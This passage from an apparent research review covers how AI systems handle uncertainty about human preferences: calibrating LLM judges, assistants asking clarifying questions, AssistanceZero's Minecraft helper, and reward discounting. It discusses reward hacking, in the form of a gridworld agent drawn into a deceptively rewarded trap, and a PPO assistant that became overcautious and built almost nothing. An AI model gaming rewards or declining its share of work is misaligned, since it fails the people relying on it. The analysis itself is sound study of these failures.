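The five opinions come from a technique that Jung and colleagues call Simulated Annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with a few examples of a different annotator's choices, and average the resulting probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. The AUROC for predicting whether the judge would agree with the human label rose from 0.642 to 0.723.

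Most of this improvement doesn't require real annotators. When the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with coin flips, the calibration error still fell to 0.113 and the AUROC rose to 0.705. Varying the prompt seems to help more than imitating particular people, though using annotators' real choices improved the results a little on AlpacaEval and more on the Reddit summaries.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether the system abstains on pairs that divide people. They collected three to five new votes on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs and calculated the share of votes for the more popular response. That share averaged 0.815 on pairs where the system abstained and 0.902 on pairs it judged, a statistically significant difference. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the relative length of the responses or in how many words the responses shared, so the system wasn't simply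 abstaining when two responses looked alike.

Abstention is modestly linked to human disagreement. If the vote shares were roughly normally distributed, a random abstained pair would have lower agreement than a random judged pair about 64% of the time. The distributional reward models described earlier did about as well at finding contested pairs. In panels this small, even an evenly divided population would give the more popular response an average of 69% to 75% of the votes. The average of 81.5% for abstained pairs therefore suggests that the system also abstained on many pairs where people mostly agreed.

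In individual cases, the system's confidence did not always match the level of agreement among annotators. Mistral-7B confidently chose a summary that only 60% of annotators preferred, and the researchers counted its choice as correct because it matched the majority. The system abstained on another pair where 75% of annotators agreed.

### Assistants that ask questions

A chatbot can handle an uncertain case by asking the user what they meant. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often three models do this without special training, in a task where the model must work out which piece to place. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns with images and 23.8% of turns with text. The newer GPT-5.5 asked in 6.2% and 8.8% respectively, and GPT-4.1 in 3.5% and 1.6%. Nearly all the questions named the piece that the model might confuse with another.

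The researchers also had each model estimate the probability that each piece was the right one. All three models asked more questions when these probabilities were more spread out. But the spread only weakly predicted which placements would be wrong, so no threshold on it cleanly separated the cases where the model should have asked from the rest. Uncertainty about what someone would like may be even harder to estimate than uncertainty about which object they mean.

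How often an assistant should ask also depends on how burdensome a question is. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) describes a single assistant that learns to take this burden as a number in its prompt. A developer could then raise that number for a user in a hurry without training a second model. REVOIR, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), instead reasons about how valuable the answer to a question would be. It uses its own model of the user, which deliberately differs from the simulated user in the tests. If the two matched exactly, the tests would overstate how well REVOIR chooses questions for real people.

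In a study with human participants, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that training an assistant to clarify unclear requests brought its results closer to the reference the participants had in mind. The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and used 1,420 fewer tokens per round, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions. All the savings came from shorter hidden reasoning, while the text the participants saw became slightly longer. Better questions can therefore reduce computation. But the study compared the trained assistant with the same assistant before training, so it doesn't isolate how much the timing of the questions matters.

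### Waiting for the person to reveal the goal

An assistant can also learn what a person wants by watching them. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at first. The off-switch game is a simple example. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in *AssistanceZero*. In it, the assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, and the house has more than $10^{400}$ possible designs.

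The assistant's neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. During training, a search algorithm uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The assistant can move, place or break a block, or wait, but it can't ask questions. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant looked only one step ahead, it would therefore place a block when it was more than 50% sure of it. When it is less sure, it can leave that part to the person and learn from what they build.

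With a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant that predicts the person's next action and acts only when it is confident, much as code-completion tools do. That assistant built 2.3% of the house and barely reduced the person's work. The result suggests that estimating a person's goal works much better than relying on confidence about their next action, though the two assistants differ in more than their rule for acting.

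Too much caution was also a problem. An assistant trained with PPO placed mostly wrong blocks early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing and left all the work to the person.

The AssistanceZero assistant also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections, often removing the remaining misplaced blocks after someone had removed one or two.

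These results measure how useful the assistant was, not whether its predictions were calibrated. The game also has one person with one fixed design, so the assistant never has to decide between people who want different houses.

### Evaluations that discourage questions

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards each response on its own. Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same problem when they had a language-model judge score responses to ambiguous requests out of 10. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A policy trained to maximize such scores would learn to answer every interpretation at once, even when a short question would save the user a lot of reading.

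They saw a similar pattern in the WildBench benchmark. Among the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive, they found six ambiguous requests to which one of the chatbots had replied with a question. The question lost in five of the six cases. With so small a sample, the true rate of losing could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%, and a result at least this bad for questions would happen 11% of the time even if questions and direct answers were equally likely to win.

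The judge may be right in individual cases, since users often prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question. But a question's value depends on the user's reply and how much it improves the next answer, and a judge that reads only one response has access to neither. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots on whole conversations instead. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it.

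### Discounting rewards without asking anyone

A system can also respond to uncertainty by lowering the reward of uncertain actions, as in the risk-averse scoring of jailbreak responses described earlier. This changes what the system does but doesn't give anyone a chance to supply the missing information.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two kinds of uncertainty in one discount. The system scores an action as

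$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average value that an ensemble predicts for the action, $\sigma_m$ is the spread among the ensemble's members, and $\sigma_h$ is the spread among annotators' ratings. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the discount, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two kinds of spread and are both 0.5 in the experiments.

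In the main test, an agent moves around a grid that contains a goal worth 10 points and a trap that appears to be worth 4 but actually harms performance. On the smallest grid, Singha compared versions of the system by how often the agent entered the trap:

| Version | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 16.2 |
| Both kinds measured, no discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for annotator spread only | 9 |
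| Discount for ensemble spread only | 4 |
| Discount for both | About 0 |

The annotators in this experiment are three programs, not people. One gives stable ratings close to the true cost, one rates the trap moderately favorably, and one rates it erratically. Singha therefore built the disagreement about the trap into the experiment, and the system only had to use it. People often disagree about responses that aren't traps, such as a long answer to a simple question.

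The size of the effect is also uncertain. For the largest grid, trap visits over the last 100 episodes fell from 141 to 10 in one table and from about 4,290 to 274 in another. On the smallest grid, the agent's true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but was still negative, so avoiding the trap didn't mean the agent did the task well.

When values are negative, the formula wrongly raises the scores of uncertain actions. With $\lambda = 2$, an action worth −4 with a combined spread of 3 scores −4/4 = −1. The system would prefer this action to one that is certainly worth −2, even though the first is worse on average and more uncertain. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values.

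The Pell Grant example shows how much benefit an assistant can lose by discounting a score instead of asking. Showing every customer the information is worth 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4 between customers. If the ensemble's members agree and $\lambda$ is 2, the discounted score is 1.2/5.4, or about 0.22, and the assistant would instead show anything certain to be worth more than that. If it asked customers about their income, it could show the information only to the 20% who gain 10 points each. The average benefit would then be 2 points, minus the burden of asking.

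### From disagreement to better deferral

None of these studies measures everything needed to show that preference uncertainty improves deferral. A study would have to measure, on the same cases, how much people disagree, whether the model's uncertainty rises with that disagreement, and whether handing the uncertain cases to people leads to better decisions.

| Study | Who gets the uncertain case | What the researchers checked the uncertainty against |
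|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Errors on pairs with one correct label |
| Jung and colleagues | A stronger judge, then nobody | Human labels, and several votes on 600 pairs |
| *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* | The model's partner | The model's own wrong placements |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The person building the house | Only the assistant's overall usefulness |
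| Singha | Nobody | Visits to a trap that simulated annotators disagree about |

Jung and colleagues come closest, because they compare the system's abstentions with real disagreement between people. But when all three judges abstain on a pair, the system doesn't send it to a person, so the study can't show whether people would handle those pairs better than the judges, or whether reviewing them would be a better use of a person's time than reviewing pairs with small margins.
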